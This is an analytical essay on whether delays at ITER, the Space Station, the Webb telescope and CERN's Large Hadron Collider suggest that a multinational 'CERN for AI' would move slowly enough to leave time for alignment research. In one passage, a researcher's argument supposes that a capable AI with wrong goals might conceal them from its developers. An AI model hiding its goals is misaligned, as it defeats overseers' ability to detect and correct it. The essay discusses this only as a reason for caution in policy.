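# Delays in Large International Science Projects as Evidence on the Pace of a Joint AI Project

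## The four projects and the argument built on them

A joint AI project is a single programme in which several states, perhaps with companies, together develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Researchers often call the idea a "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the phrase to three earlier projects: the European particle physics laboratory CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER. The comparison is based on cost, since each project needed more capital than a university, or in some cases a country, could raise alone, and the same is becoming true of frontier AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) instead uses ITER and CERN as models for gathering the world's experts to do safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the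 CERN analogy imperfect but praises the way CERN grew one accelerator at a time.

The same projects, along with NASA's James Webb Space Telescope, also serve as evidence about speed. They ran late, some by years. Some supporters of a joint AI project hope it would move slowly too, because that might leave more time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend.

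### What the projects are and who runs them

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in the south of France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a gas so hot that atomic nuclei fuse, and it is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), a Council of members' representatives directs the work. The Council must be unanimous to appoint or replace the director-general, set the total budget, change how members share the cost or admit a new member. On most other matters, including the annual budget, members seek consensus and, if they can't reach it, hold a vote weighted by contribution.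 Europe, as host, carries 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 percent each, by ITER's figures. Nine-tenths of the contributions come as finished components, systems or buildings rather than money. Each member procures its share through a Domestic Agency, which has its own staff and budget and contracts directly with industry, so the director-general is responsible for a machine whose parts are mostly ordered by these seven agencies.

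The International Space Station is an inhabited laboratory in low orbit, about as large as a football field. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states that act as one through the European Space Agency (ESA). Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints their 1998 agreement. NASA, the American space agency, leads the overall programme and the engineering that joins the pieces, while each partner designs, manages and owns the elements it supplies. The partners aim for consensus, but if they cannot reach it, NASA decides as the biggest contributor. A partner that disagrees can appeal, ultimately to the heads of the agencies. Lyn Wigbels, who helped negotiate the arrangement for NASA, explained in NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) that NASA has this role because somebody has to be responsible for clear and timely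 decisions, above all in an emergency. Each partner pays for its own part, subject to the funds its government makes available, and they barter to avoid sending cash across borders. For example, ESA agreed to supply two connecting modules and other equipment, and in return NASA agreed to launch Europe's Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle.

The James Webb Space Telescope is an infrared observatory with a 6.5-metre mirror, stationed about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. NASA has overall responsibility for the mission and Northrop Grumman is the main industrial partner, according to *Unprecedented Infrared Sensitivity* by STScI, the Baltimore institute that operates the telescope. ESA supplied one instrument, half of another and the Ariane 5 rocket, and European astronomers received at least 15 percent of the observing time in exchange, according to ESA's *Europe's role in Webb*. Canada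 supplied the guidance sensor and a further instrument. American taxpayers paid most of the cost. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported an estimated project cost of about $9.7 billion in its *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021).

CERN, on the French-Swiss border near Geneva, builds and runs particle accelerators. It is a permanent laboratory established by treaty, and its highest authority is a Council of its member states. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each state sends two delegates and has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, though the Council tries to get close to unanimity. The members pay cash into a common budget on a scale based on national income, as CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) shows. For 2026 CERN sets Germany's share at about 20.4 percent, France's at 13.0 percent and Estonia's at under 0.2 percent,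 though each has the same single vote in the Council. A state's share matters more in the Finance Committee, where the 2010 recommendation on contributions needed support from two-thirds of the states and from states paying at least 51 percent of the total.

All four projects are multinational, but they share control to very different degrees. One member can block ITER's total budget, a majority can outvote a member at CERN, NASA breaks deadlocks on the Station, and Webb was an American mission with foreign instruments and a foreign rocket. If shared governance slows projects, it should have slowed ITER much more than Webb.

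### Baselines, critical paths and contributions

A project is late relative to a baseline, which is its approved plan of scope, schedule and cost. ITER's 2016 baseline scheduled a brief, low-energy test of the machine for 2025. In July 2024, Director-General Pietro Barabaschi presented a replacement that drops this test and starts with a research campaign on a more complete machine in 2034 (ITER, *Press Conference Summary*, 2024). Replacing a baseline is called rebaselining. Managers then measure progress against the new dates, so a project can be years behind its original plan but on time by its current one. NASA rebaselines a project when its estimated development cost exceeds the baseline figure by 30 percent or more.

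The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest possible finish date. Housebuilding is the simplest example, and GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path*, part of its scheduling guidance, takes its examples from there. Suppose the foundations take three weeks, the frame four and the roof two, one after another. Meanwhile a workshop spends five weeks making kitchen cabinets, which the builders need only once the roof is on. The house is ready for its cabinets after nine weeks. If the frame takes two weeks longer than planned, everything after it moves by two weeks. The cabinets could take two weeks longer without delaying anything, because they have four weeks to spare. But if they take six weeks longer, they arrive after eleven weeks, so the builders have to wait for them and the cabinets become the critical path.

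Russia's Service Module, which held the early living quarters and life support, was a component of this sort for the Space Station. GAO's *Space Station* (1999) explains that permanent habitation could not begin without it, so any delay to the module also delayed the crew. A late experiment would have held up mainly that experiment. On a complicated project, several chains can be nearly equal in length. Satnews' *The US Government Accounting Office (GAO) Examines The James Webb Space Telescope* (2015) reports the auditors' finding that every element and major subsystem of Webb was within weeks of becoming the critical path. When a project is that tightly scheduled, almost any supplier, foreign or domestic, can delay all of it.

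Members can contribute to a joint project in two ways. An in-kind contribution is a finished component that a member supplies in place of money, such as the spectrograph that ESA supplied for Webb. A cash contribution is money that a member pays to the central organisation, which then places the contracts. France's contribution to CERN for 2026, for example, is 159.7 million Swiss francs. In-kind contributions appeal to governments because they keep the spending with their own industry. Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, adds in *What is the European contribution to ITER?* that the value of a contribution then does not change with exchange rates. An organisation that holds the cash can, at least in principle, take a failing contract elsewhere, but one that is waiting for a member's component depends on that member's budget and industry. ESA acknowledges that its Station barters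 similarly exposed it to its partners' risks, "in particular schedule".

### Why anyone would want a slower project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, explained why in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A capable system with the wrong goals might conceal them, so researchers cannot count on seeing a failure in time to learn from it. They may have to halt several times and restart training runs with a different design. Safety measures can also take time, for instance by making a training run longer. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too little. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research, but thinks a few years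 might be enough with help from trustworthy AI researchers.

That argument supports taking more time but not a joint project. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and then each regulate its own companies, and Kokotajlo considers a monopoly on advanced AI a danger in itself.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer to the hope at issue here. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The note argues that a coalition with at least a short-term monopoly would have breathing space, and that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. But it also lists bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project, because bureaucracy could let competitors get ahead or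 lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous technology. So the author wants the project's leaders to be able to slow down when it matters, but fears delays that the institution would cause whether anyone wanted them or not. Late megaprojects such as ITER, which nobody intended to delay, are mostly evidence about the unwanted kind.

### The argument in four premises

Put plainly, the argument from the record runs as follows.

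1. The four projects ran late.
2. Multinational governance was a main cause of the lateness.
3. The same cause would act on AI development.
4. Alignment research could use the time lost.

The conclusion is that a joint AI project would give alignment research time that it would otherwise lack. Any one of the premises can be false while the other three are true, and the argument needs all of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, taking the earlier ones as given, would put the whole chain at about 41 percent. (A broken chain does not make the conclusion false. A joint project might go slowly because its members decided that it should, and then it hardly matters why ITER was late.)

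Few people dispute that the projects were late, but lateness is weaker evidence of slowness than it seems, because a missed date may only mean that the schedule was too optimistic. A builder who promises a house in six months and finishes in nine is late, but still faster than one who promises it in twelve months and finishes on time. The relevant question for AI is whether a joint project would be slower than the national or private projects that would otherwise do the work.

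The delays may be due to technical difficulty rather than governance. These projects include many components that nobody had made before at the required size or precision. The largest of ITER's magnet systems has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes, compared with 370 tonnes for the current record holder, a detector magnet at CERN. Webb needed an unprecedented sunshield, as large as a tennis court and folded for launch. A single country attempting either project might have been just as late. Telling these explanations apart requires comparisons with national projects of similar difficulty, or evidence linking particular delays to particular rules.

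Even if governance was to blame, it matters which part of it was. If the trouble at ITER came from seven agencies buying components separately, a joint AI project could avoid it by collecting cash and buying its chips from one supplier. If it came from the need for unanimity, a project with the same voting rule would probably have the same problem, whatever it was building.

Usable delay is lost calendar time in which alignment research gets something it would otherwise lack, such as access to a new model before its developers build a stronger one. Institutional drag is lost calendar time that uses up staff, money or political support without helping alignment research. Whether a delay is usable depends partly on rivals, because a slow joint project just falls behind if they continue at full speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence,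 argue in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an international collaboration would have the time it needs only under a ban everywhere else. They also doubt that time would be enough, and write that an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can. That objection applies to a well-run project as much as to a slow one, and Kokotajlo, who thinks the problem is probably solvable given enough time, would not accept it.

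The premises about transfer and use are separate, and evidence for one can count against the other. If the members spent a year arguing over which of them would host the data centre, the dispute would be typical of a multinational project and would support the prediction that AI development will suffer the same delays. But alignment researchers would have no new model to study and no extra computing power during that year, while the project would still be paying its staff. If the members instead had a finished model and could not agree to train a larger one, a year of argument would give researchers a system to test and time to test it, provided the project gave them access and nobody outside overtook it.

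## How late the projects are, and how lateness is measured

All four projects were between three and eighteen years late against the first official dates for the machines they went on to build. ITER's earliest date, 2016 for the end of construction, comes from GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2007), and its later dates come from ITER's own schedules. NASA set the dates for the Station and Webb, and CERN set those for the Large Hadron Collider, its largest accelerator. The years in brackets show when each date was in force.

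| Project and milestone | First official date | Later official dates | Actual or current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, first operation | 2016 (2007) | 2018 (2008); November 2019 (2010); 2020 (2014); December 2025 (2016) | 2034 (current plan) |
| Space Station, assembly complete | June 2002 (1994) | 2004 (1999); 2010 (2004) | May 2011, American segment |
| Webb, launch | June 2014 (2009) | October 2018 (2011); March 2021 (2018); October 2021 (2020) | 25 December 2021 |
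| Large Hadron Collider, first beams | 2005 (1996) | 2007 (2002); May 2008 (2007) | 10 September 2008 |

The length of a delay depends on which planned date it is measured from. President Reagan told NASA in January 1984 to build a space station within a decade, so the Station was about 17 years late by his timetable and nine by the one NASA adopted after Russia joined. Long before NASA approved a baseline for Webb, its planners hoped to launch it in 2007. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as ITER's original target, which shortens the delay by two years.

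The end dates are no more definite. Russia docked a large laboratory module at the Station ten years after NASA had finished the American segment. CERN's collider circulated beams in September 2008, but an accident nine days later delayed its first collisions until November 2009.

### One rebaselining, several delays

Until 2024, ITER's headline milestone was first plasma, when the machine would first turn gas into the hot, electrically charged state in which fusion can happen. Substantial fusion power requires a fuel of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and ITER has always planned to introduce that fuel years after first plasma.

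In June 2008 the ITER Council moved first plasma from 2016 to 2018 and expected deuterium-tritium fusion in 2023, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Update* (2010). A year later it kept the 2018 date but set deuterium-tritium fusion for 2026. That is a slip of three years by Fusion Power Associates' dates, but Science (2009) put it at 18 months to two years. The Council's announcement, in ITER (2009), presented the 2026 date as unchanged, saying it was "maintaining" it.

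In July 2010 the Council approved the full baseline, which set first plasma for November 2019 and deuterium-tritium operation for March 2027 (ITER, 2010). By 2014 first plasma had moved to 2020, and Bob Iotti, who chaired the Council, told Science (2014) that the project had no "realistic, believable" schedule. In June 2016 the Council endorsed December 2025 for first plasma (ITER, 2016), and that November it approved a schedule with deuterium-tritium operation starting in 2035.

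By ITER's own comparison, the 2024 baseline delays first operation by nine years, from 2025 to 2034. It delays full magnetic energy by about three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation by about four, from 2035 to 2039. Experiments with deuterium alone are still planned for about 2035, so by that milestone the project is hardly late.

The nine-year figure is so much larger because ITER changed what the first milestone means. The brief test in the 2016 plan would have used a hydrogen plasma at 100 kiloamperes, 1/150 of the full current, before the first of four further stages of assembly. In the 2024 plan, the machine starts with its heat-exhaust system and shield blocks already in place, and 27 months of research follow. The 2034 milestone is a much bigger achievement than the 2025 one, so the nine years between them don't measure the delay to a single milestone.

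ITER's managers go further and treat the old milestone as nearly worthless. Barabaschi called it "rather symbolic" in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. This is fair as a scientific judgement, since nobody needed ITER to make a weak hydrogen plasma. But the members also wanted an engineering test. Science reported that in 2009 they chose to build in stages so that engineers could make corrections if something went wrong early. In November 2016, the Council still argued that the staged approach "increases confidence and minimizes risk" (ITER, 2016).

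A test of the assembled machine in 2025 might have exposed a leak or a faulty magnet before crews had filled the interior with equipment. Under the new plan, crews would find some of those faults only in the 2030s. ITER is trying to compensate by cooling several magnets to their operating temperature before installation and by leaving more time for commissioning. Losing the first plasma planned for 2025 therefore matters, though far less than losing nine years of research.

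The three- and four-year figures also have a weakness, because they compare one forecast with another. ITER had acknowledged since October 2020 that it could not achieve first plasma in 2025. The 2016 plan scheduled deuterium-tritium operation for 2035, after first plasma, so that date was already doubtful when ITER measured the delay against it. Nobody knows whether the project would have met the 2035 date or will meet the 2039 one.

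Deuterium-tritium operation is still a better guide to delay over the whole project than first plasma, because its meaning has changed less. It has slipped 16 years, from 2023 to 2039. The main scientific goal has slipped 20 years. When first plasma was due in 2018, the US National Academies gave 2024 as the target for producing 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds. The target date in the current baseline is 2044 for the same level of performance, defined as fusion power at least ten times the heating power, according to Barabaschi in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*.

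### How a late project can be on schedule

ITER now reports that it is on schedule, and by the usual measure it is. That measure is the schedule performance index, the value of the work done divided by the value of the work planned by the same date:

schedule performance index = value of work done / value of work planned

Value here means budgeted cost. A task budgeted at €10 million counts as €10 million once the team has finished it, whatever the team spent. ITER's *Project Management* explains that a score of 1.0 or higher means the work is on time or ahead of the baseline.

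Suppose a project has €1,000 million of work to do over ten years, at €100 million a year. After five years its teams should have finished €500 million of work but have finished only €300 million. The index is 300 / 500, or 0.6. The managers then adopt a new baseline that spreads the remaining €700 million evenly over another ten years. Two years later the teams have done another €140 million of work, as the new plan requires, and the index is 140 / 140, or 1.0. Against the original plan it would be 440 / 700, or about 0.63, and the project is due to finish in year 15 instead of year 10.

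This is not dishonest. Managers need to know whether their current plan is working, and comparing each month's work with an abandoned plan would not tell them.

ITER's figures follow the same pattern. The index was roughly 0.6 before 2023, according to an article from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics forum. Barabaschi reports 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, and his slides (Barabaschi 2026, in *ITER*) give 1.03. Slides by Becoulet, another ITER official, give 0.99 for 2024. ITER's website describes its schedule and cost indices as "well above 1.0" since January 2024, which overstates the schedule figures.

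Part of this improvement comes from measuring against a new baseline. ITER has tracked its work against that baseline since January 2024 but submitted it to the Council only in June, so teams had already done some of the planned work before the members received the plan. The work also sped up. Barabaschi reports that the project carried out 30 percent more work in 2024 than in any previous year, a comparison that does not depend on the dates in the new plan.

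The index can mislead even when the baseline is sensible. It weights tasks by cost and ignores the critical path, so a project can score 1.0 by finishing expensive work early while one cheap valve holds up everything else. The index also drifts back towards 1.0 as a late project nears its end, and reaches 1.0 even if the project finishes five years late, because the work done eventually equals all the work planned.

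Counting milestones avoids the weighting by cost, but a small milestone counts for as much as a large one. Fusion for Energy's *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026) reports that Europe's Domestic Agency met 91 percent of a set of milestones in 2025, which is not equivalent to an index of 0.91. Meeting early milestones also does not guarantee that a project will meet later ones. In 2016 ITER met all 19 of its milestones for the year, on time and on budget, and the ITER Council took this as a sign that the members could deliver on the new schedule. Four years later, the project could no longer meet the main date in that schedule.

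### ITER at the end of 2026

Progress on the critical path is better evidence, and ITER is doing well on it. Crews are assembling the core of the machine from nine sector modules. Each module joins a slice of the ring-shaped vacuum vessel to its thermal shield and two large magnet coils. According to ITER (2025), the Council identified this work as the critical path. ITER (2026) reports that crews finished installing the sixth module on 28 July 2026, almost six months early, and that ITER moved the expected date for the last one from December 2027 to mid-2027.

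Crews lowered the seventh module between two others already in place on 25 and 26 November, with 48 millimetres to spare at the tightest point. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate that the project is about six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, and reports that ITER's assembly manager expects the last two modules to be in by early spring 2027. The teams have become much faster with practice. Assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021, and Barabaschi gives 7.5 and 6.5 months for the first two of the present series.

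The earlier attempt is a reason for caution. ITER's *Sector module insertion* reports that crews installed one module in May 2022 and removed it for repair 14 months later. The number of modules in place fell from one to zero before it reached seven.

After the ninth sector, crews must still weld the sectors into a closed ring and fit the interior, which includes 440 shield blocks, 54 heat-exhaust cassettes and 18 kilometres of cable. They are due to close the cryostat, the large vacuum chamber around the whole machine, in 2033. The project could lose its six-month lead during the remaining work, which will take about six years and is mostly unprecedented. Even if it keeps the whole lead, first operation will come more than 17 years after the original date.

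### What distorts the record

Some of ITER's delay comes from overly optimistic promises, because the project often announced dates close to its best case. The headline date in the 2010 baseline, November 2019, was the "early finish" in a schedule analysis that put the late finish at July 2021, according to IPFN, a Portuguese fusion institute. In 2016 outside reviewers called December 2025 the earliest possible date and warned that the estimates included no contingency (Kramer 2016, *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*). The Department of Energy of the United States, an ITER member, thought at the time that 2028 was more realistic, according to Physics World. A start in 2034 is nine years late measured from 2025 but six years late measured from 2028, so by the US estimate a third of the headline delay came from the optimistic date.

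Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of very large projects, doubts that such promises are all honest mistakes. In an article for the Cato Institute, he writes that misinformation about costs, schedules, benefits and risks is the norm, and that about one in ten megaprojects finishes on schedule. Some of this is optimism bias, which affects sincere planners too. But promoters also have a motive to underestimate deliberately, a practice Flyvbjerg elsewhere calls strategic misrepresentation. A project that looks quick and cheap is more likely to win approval, especially when it competes with others for funds, and stopping it once construction is under way means writing off the money already spent.

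Some people defend the practice. Flyvbjerg discusses the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that ignorance helps projects get started, since nobody would build anything large if they knew the real costs and difficulties in advance. Flyvbjerg also cites an especially candid version of the argument, from a newspaper column by former San Francisco mayor Willie Brown about an overrun on the city's new bus terminal.

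ITER's record fits both honest optimism and deliberate underestimation, which are hard to tell apart from outside. GAO reported in 2007 that the US Department of Energy could not produce a definitive cost and schedule for its share because the ITER Organization had not finished designing the reactor. Ignorance alone could explain the 2016 date. But the members also bargained over dates. In November 2009, according to Fusion Power Associates, the European Union and some other members proposed postponing first operation again, and others objected. A date negotiated this way is partly a political settlement, so missing it is weaker evidence of slow work than missing an engineer's honest estimate.

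Cancelled projects also distort the record, because they have no completion date from which to measure a delay. In 1993, for example, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator that would have been larger than CERN's. Leaving out such cases makes large science projects look more punctual than they are. It may also make multinational projects look worse than national ones, if treaties keep troubled multinational projects from being cancelled.

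ITER's treaty probably helps keep members in the project even when it runs late. GAO's 2014 audit *Fusion Energy* explained that a member that withdraws must still pay for all its assigned components and its cash contributions to construction. Because leaving would save so little, governments have a strong reason to stay, and the project can go on to become very late. A legislature could simply cancel a purely national project in similar trouble. Even ITER abandoned an earlier design. After the United States stopped participating in the late 1990s, the remaining partners responded with a smaller and cheaper machine. ITER's slippage figures leave out any schedule for the larger one.

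### Measuring pace

Slippage also leaves out the time before the first baseline. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to pursue fusion together in 1985, and the members signed the ITER treaty 21 years later. A deadlock over the site took up about 18 months of that time, according to Physics World's timeline. If governments spent three years negotiating a joint AI project that then met every date in its plan, its slippage would be zero, but it would be three years behind a company that had started when the negotiations began and worked at the same speed.

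Elapsed time is a better measure of pace than schedule slip. It runs from the decision to go ahead to a milestone whose meaning stays fixed. Projects can rank differently on the two measures. The Station slipped by almost nine years and Webb by seven and a half, but the Station took less time overall. It took about 17 years from Russia's entry in 1993 to the completion of the American segment, while Webb took about 19 from the award of its main contract in 2002 to its launch. The Large Hadron Collider took just under 14 years from its first approval in 1994. ITER will take more than 32 years from the signing of its treaty to deuterium-tritium operation, if it keeps to its current plan.

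These durations depend on the choice of starting point and, like slippage, don't show how much of the time was due to governance and how much to technical difficulty. But unlike slippage, they don't depend on the promised completion date. Slippage is still useful for judging promises. If the sponsors of a joint AI project announced that a model would be finished in 2030, ITER's history would be a good reason to expect it after 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect it after a rival company's model.

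## What management reviews found at ITER

Article 18 of ITER's treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years, according to the text reproduced in Garant's *Article 18 Management Assessment*. The assessor judges whether the ITER Organization, the central body in France, has been managed soundly. The Council decides the scope of the assessment, and the assessor reports only to the Council.

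The 2013 assessment was the third, and much harsher than the first two. The Council assigned it to Madia & Associates, an American firm headed by William Madia, who had directed two American national laboratories. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names two other Americans who helped him, the Berkeley professor Charles Shank and the former deputy energy secretary T. J. Glauthier. ITER (2014) announced that the Council had unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation at a special session in February 2014.

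The ITER Council did not publish the assessment. Science reported that only Council members and a few senior managers could read it. Bob Iotti, the Council's chair, said the members feared that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement would conclude that the project was a major failure, which he thought was not what the assessors meant. ITER's leaders also worried that the findings, along with further delays, could lead governments to withdraw funding.

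The New Yorker then published a leaked copy of the executive summary. In it, the assessors called the project's leadership weak and warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control" (Physics Today, *Turmoil at ITER continues*, 2014). Claessens's *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (2020) quotes a passage describing an academic culture in which staff debated at length and nobody took responsibility for the key decisions. The assessors wanted a new director-general, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule and better systems engineering (making separately designed parts fit together). The full assessment is still officially unpublished, so outsiders know the reasoning behind these findings mostly from the summary and from officials who read the rest.

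### How particular rules cost time

According to Science, the assessors found that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions and that this had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The treaty requires unanimity on only a few large matters, so at least some of the delay came from the members' reluctance to outvote each other. They could have overcome that reluctance without changing the rules.

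When everyone must agree, one government can hold up a decision until the others meet its terms. The members may also settle on a number that nobody has calculated, as happened with ITER's first budget, according to *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of ITER's engineering handbook. In 2007 ITER's staff estimated the cost, and their dates put the end of construction around 2019. Their managers thought the Council would never accept the cost estimates, so they cut them drastically and proposed finishing in 2016. The Council then asked a group of reviewers to look at the reduced costs. Most of the reviewers wanted to cut another 5 percent and a minority wanted 15, so they compromised on 10.

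Three of the 18 years between the target date of 2016 and the current one of 2034 were already in the plan before construction began. The same thing happened in 2016, when the project set 2025 as the date for first plasma although its own schedule simulation indicated 2028. Unrealistic dates like these can also waste time, because agencies and contractors plan around drawings and parts that will not arrive on time.

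The members also divided jobs among themselves. When the new managers discussed staffing in 2006, every member wanted a senior post, and the project expected fewer than half the junior posts requested by that September, which slowed the team's growth. Japan named the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor, and the members later let it name the second. Science reported that the nationalities of the senior managers, and of the staff as a whole, had to reflect each member's share of the funding. If the best candidate for a post has the wrong nationality, ITER must keep looking or hire someone less able, and either choice causes delay.

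Osamu Motojima, the second director-general, told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified person. Iotti replied that Motojima always had the power to do so but was not always willing to resist political pressure.

When seven governments each want a senior post, they tend to create many of them. The ITER Organization had 565 employees in 2014, and the assessors thought it could remove a whole level of management and make decisions faster. Iotti expected to cut the number of senior managers by half or more. Each extra level causes delay because an engineer's question has to wait for another manager on its way up, and so does the answer on its way down.

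Probably the most damaging arrangement was that the ITER Organization wrote the specifications for components that the Domestic Agencies bought from their own budgets. Until 2015, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*, the ITER Organization had no adequate way to compensate an agency for a design change that raised its costs. If the designers moved a pipe, for example, and an agency had to spend €5 million rebuilding a wall, the designers would bear none of that cost and the agency would have nothing to gain by accepting the change. The agency could complain to its government's delegate on the Council, who could put pressure on the director-general and, if the Council acted only by unanimity, delay a decision for months. *Science* reported that agencies did go behind the central managers' backs in this way. Iotti called the antagonism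 between the ITER Organization and the agencies one of the project's biggest problems.

Such disputes delayed the reactor buildings. In June 2013, work on the reactor's foundations stopped for eight months because of disagreements over the design. Fusion for Energy, the European agency, had agreed to start building with design data for only the first floor of the reactor complex, with the ITER Organization to deliver the data for the other seven floors in stages. The data came late, and the designers kept making changes. Some of the agency's work, especially the buildings, fell up to about 45 months behind schedule.

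That account comes from the European agency, which had an obvious interest in blaming the centre. Spears and colleagues describe the agency putting pressure on the centre too. It pushed hard for a thinner base slab, 1.5 metres deep, to save money on construction, but never got the saving. Both accounts are consistent with the assessors' view that split responsibility made small problems last a long time.

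### The reforms of 2015

In March 2015 the Council appointed Bernard Bigot, the head of France's atomic energy commission, as director-general. In *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, an article he wrote for Nature and IFPiLM reproduced, Bigot blamed ITER's troubles mainly on the lack of a clearly defined authority over the entire project. He told E&E News that each day spent waiting for a design or procurement decision cost more than $1 million.

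Several of his reforms dealt with the argument over who pays. The members set up a reserve fund to compensate agencies for changes that the central designers requested. In the example of the pipe and the wall, the fund would cover the €5 million, and the agency would have much less reason to appeal to the Council. A new Executive Project Board brought the director-general and the agencies together to make decisions quickly, so the people most likely to object took part in those decisions. ITER and Fusion for Energy also merged their building staffs into a single team of 64.

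In June 2015 Bigot blocked further changes that would affect the design of the buildings. Within about six months Fusion for Energy had finished the design of three levels of the reactor complex and approved a fourth. It reported that its schedule index, calculated from milestones, rose from an average of 63 percent in 2014 to 78 percent in 2015. According to ITER, an independent review for the Council found in 2016 that the project as a whole was making tangible progress on schedule. Fusion Power Associates noted at the time that the Council released the review to the members' governments but not to the public.

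The finished drawings are better evidence than the index. Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues (2018), in *The European Contribution to ITER*, an evaluation for the European Commission, also describe a turnaround from mid-2015, but they note that managers updated the list of milestones every year, so a good score on the index may partly reflect an easier list. By 2020, late deliveries of vital components were again delaying the project, so the reforms had fixed only some of the causes of delay.

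### Misshapen joints and corroded pipes

In 2014, a press article reposted in IFPiLM's *Iterative processes* argued that leadership and project management, not nuclear physics or large-scale engineering, had held ITER back. This became much harder to argue after engineers found serious faults in two major components.

One problem was in the vacuum vessel. Each of its nine sectors consists of four segments that the manufacturer welds together. Crews in France will join the sectors with automatic welding machines in a narrow gap, so the edges of neighbouring sectors have to match closely. Noh (2025) explains in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the manufacturers cut these edges to shape on the separate segments, before welding the segments together. Welds shrink as they cool, and nobody had compensated for the shrinkage, so the edges moved out of position. Cutting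 the edges after welding the segments would have avoided the problem.

Hyundai Heavy Industries, working for South Korea's Domestic Agency, began the first sector in 2012 and finished it in 2020. Spears and colleagues report that the head of the Korean agency asked for more time to repair the sector before shipping it. Bigot feared more delay and had it shipped anyway, reasoning that crews could repair it in France, even after lowering it into the reactor pit. Crews lowered it on 11 May 2022, during Bigot's final illness. A detailed study later found that repair in the pit was impractical because workers could barely reach the edges and their tools would hit surrounding equipment.

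The second fault was in the thermal shields, metal panels that stand between the vessel and the magnets, which have to stay extremely cold. About 23 kilometres of cooling pipe are welded to the panels' surfaces. In December 2021 engineers testing newly delivered panels found three leaks. The cause was stress corrosion cracking, in which a chemical slowly eats into metal that is under strain. NucNet reported ITER's explanation that bending and welding had left the pipes under stress, and that chlorine residues near the welds had corroded them. The residues probably came from the panels' silver-coating process, since Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, in a paper also called *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, advise against silver-coating such welds for that reason.

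The engineers needed nine months to discover how widespread the damage was. They suspected a local fault because all three leaks were in panels around the vessel's openings, which have about one kilometre of pipe. They found corrosion cracks in the other pipes in September 2022, four months after the first module had gone into the pit. Most of the cracks were less than 0.3 millimetres deep, in pipe walls about 2 millimetres thick. But nobody would be able to reach the shields once crews had closed the machine, and a cooling leak during operation could have been disastrous for the schedule. ITER decided to remove the module and take it apart, which it expected to delay the project by about three years.

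The engineers cut 2 millimetres off the shield panels where the old cooling pipes had been, and replaced all the pipes with ones made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. They also had two new shields made in case the repairs failed. Some panels corroded further on the way to the repair shop, because their silver coating was too thin and they had stood in humid air at a port after a customs inspection. The engineers therefore removed the silver and polished the steel underneath, since polished steel reflects heat nearly as well. On the vessel, welders built up the edges where metal was missing, and technicians cut them to shape with portable milling machines designed for the job. Crews began reassembling the first module in September 2024.

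Divided responsibility could have made such faults more likely, or slower to find. The manufacturers, the agencies and the ITER Organization each had their own quality controls. The central engineers had to deal with a manufacturer through its agency, and even a direct conversation required safeguards for commercial secrets. A defect could easily be missed under these arrangements, and more direct inspection might have caught a coating thinner than specified.

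The Korean agency knew about the problem with the vessel and asked for time to fix it. The director-general, who had more authority than his predecessors, was told about the problem but overruled the agency to save time. Weak central authority, which Bigot had complained of in 2015, can't explain that decision. Shipping the vessel unrepaired may have done little harm, since the corroded pipes would have forced crews to take the module apart anyway. The corrosion came from bad chemistry on a weld, which could just as easily have happened in a project run by one country, and the slow diagnosis seems to have come from a reasonable but wrong guess about where the damage was.

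### The regulator and the reforms since 2022

Two other causes of delay had little to do with the number of members. The pandemic disrupted the workforce and shipping from 2020, although key parts were already late by then. In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding the vessel sectors together, which halted a central part of the assembly. ITER counts as a nuclear installation under French rules because it will use radioactive tritium, though those rules were written mainly for conventional nuclear power plants. A purely French reactor of the same design would have needed the same permission. The regulator's halt overlapped with the repairs, so adding the two delays together would count some of the time twice.

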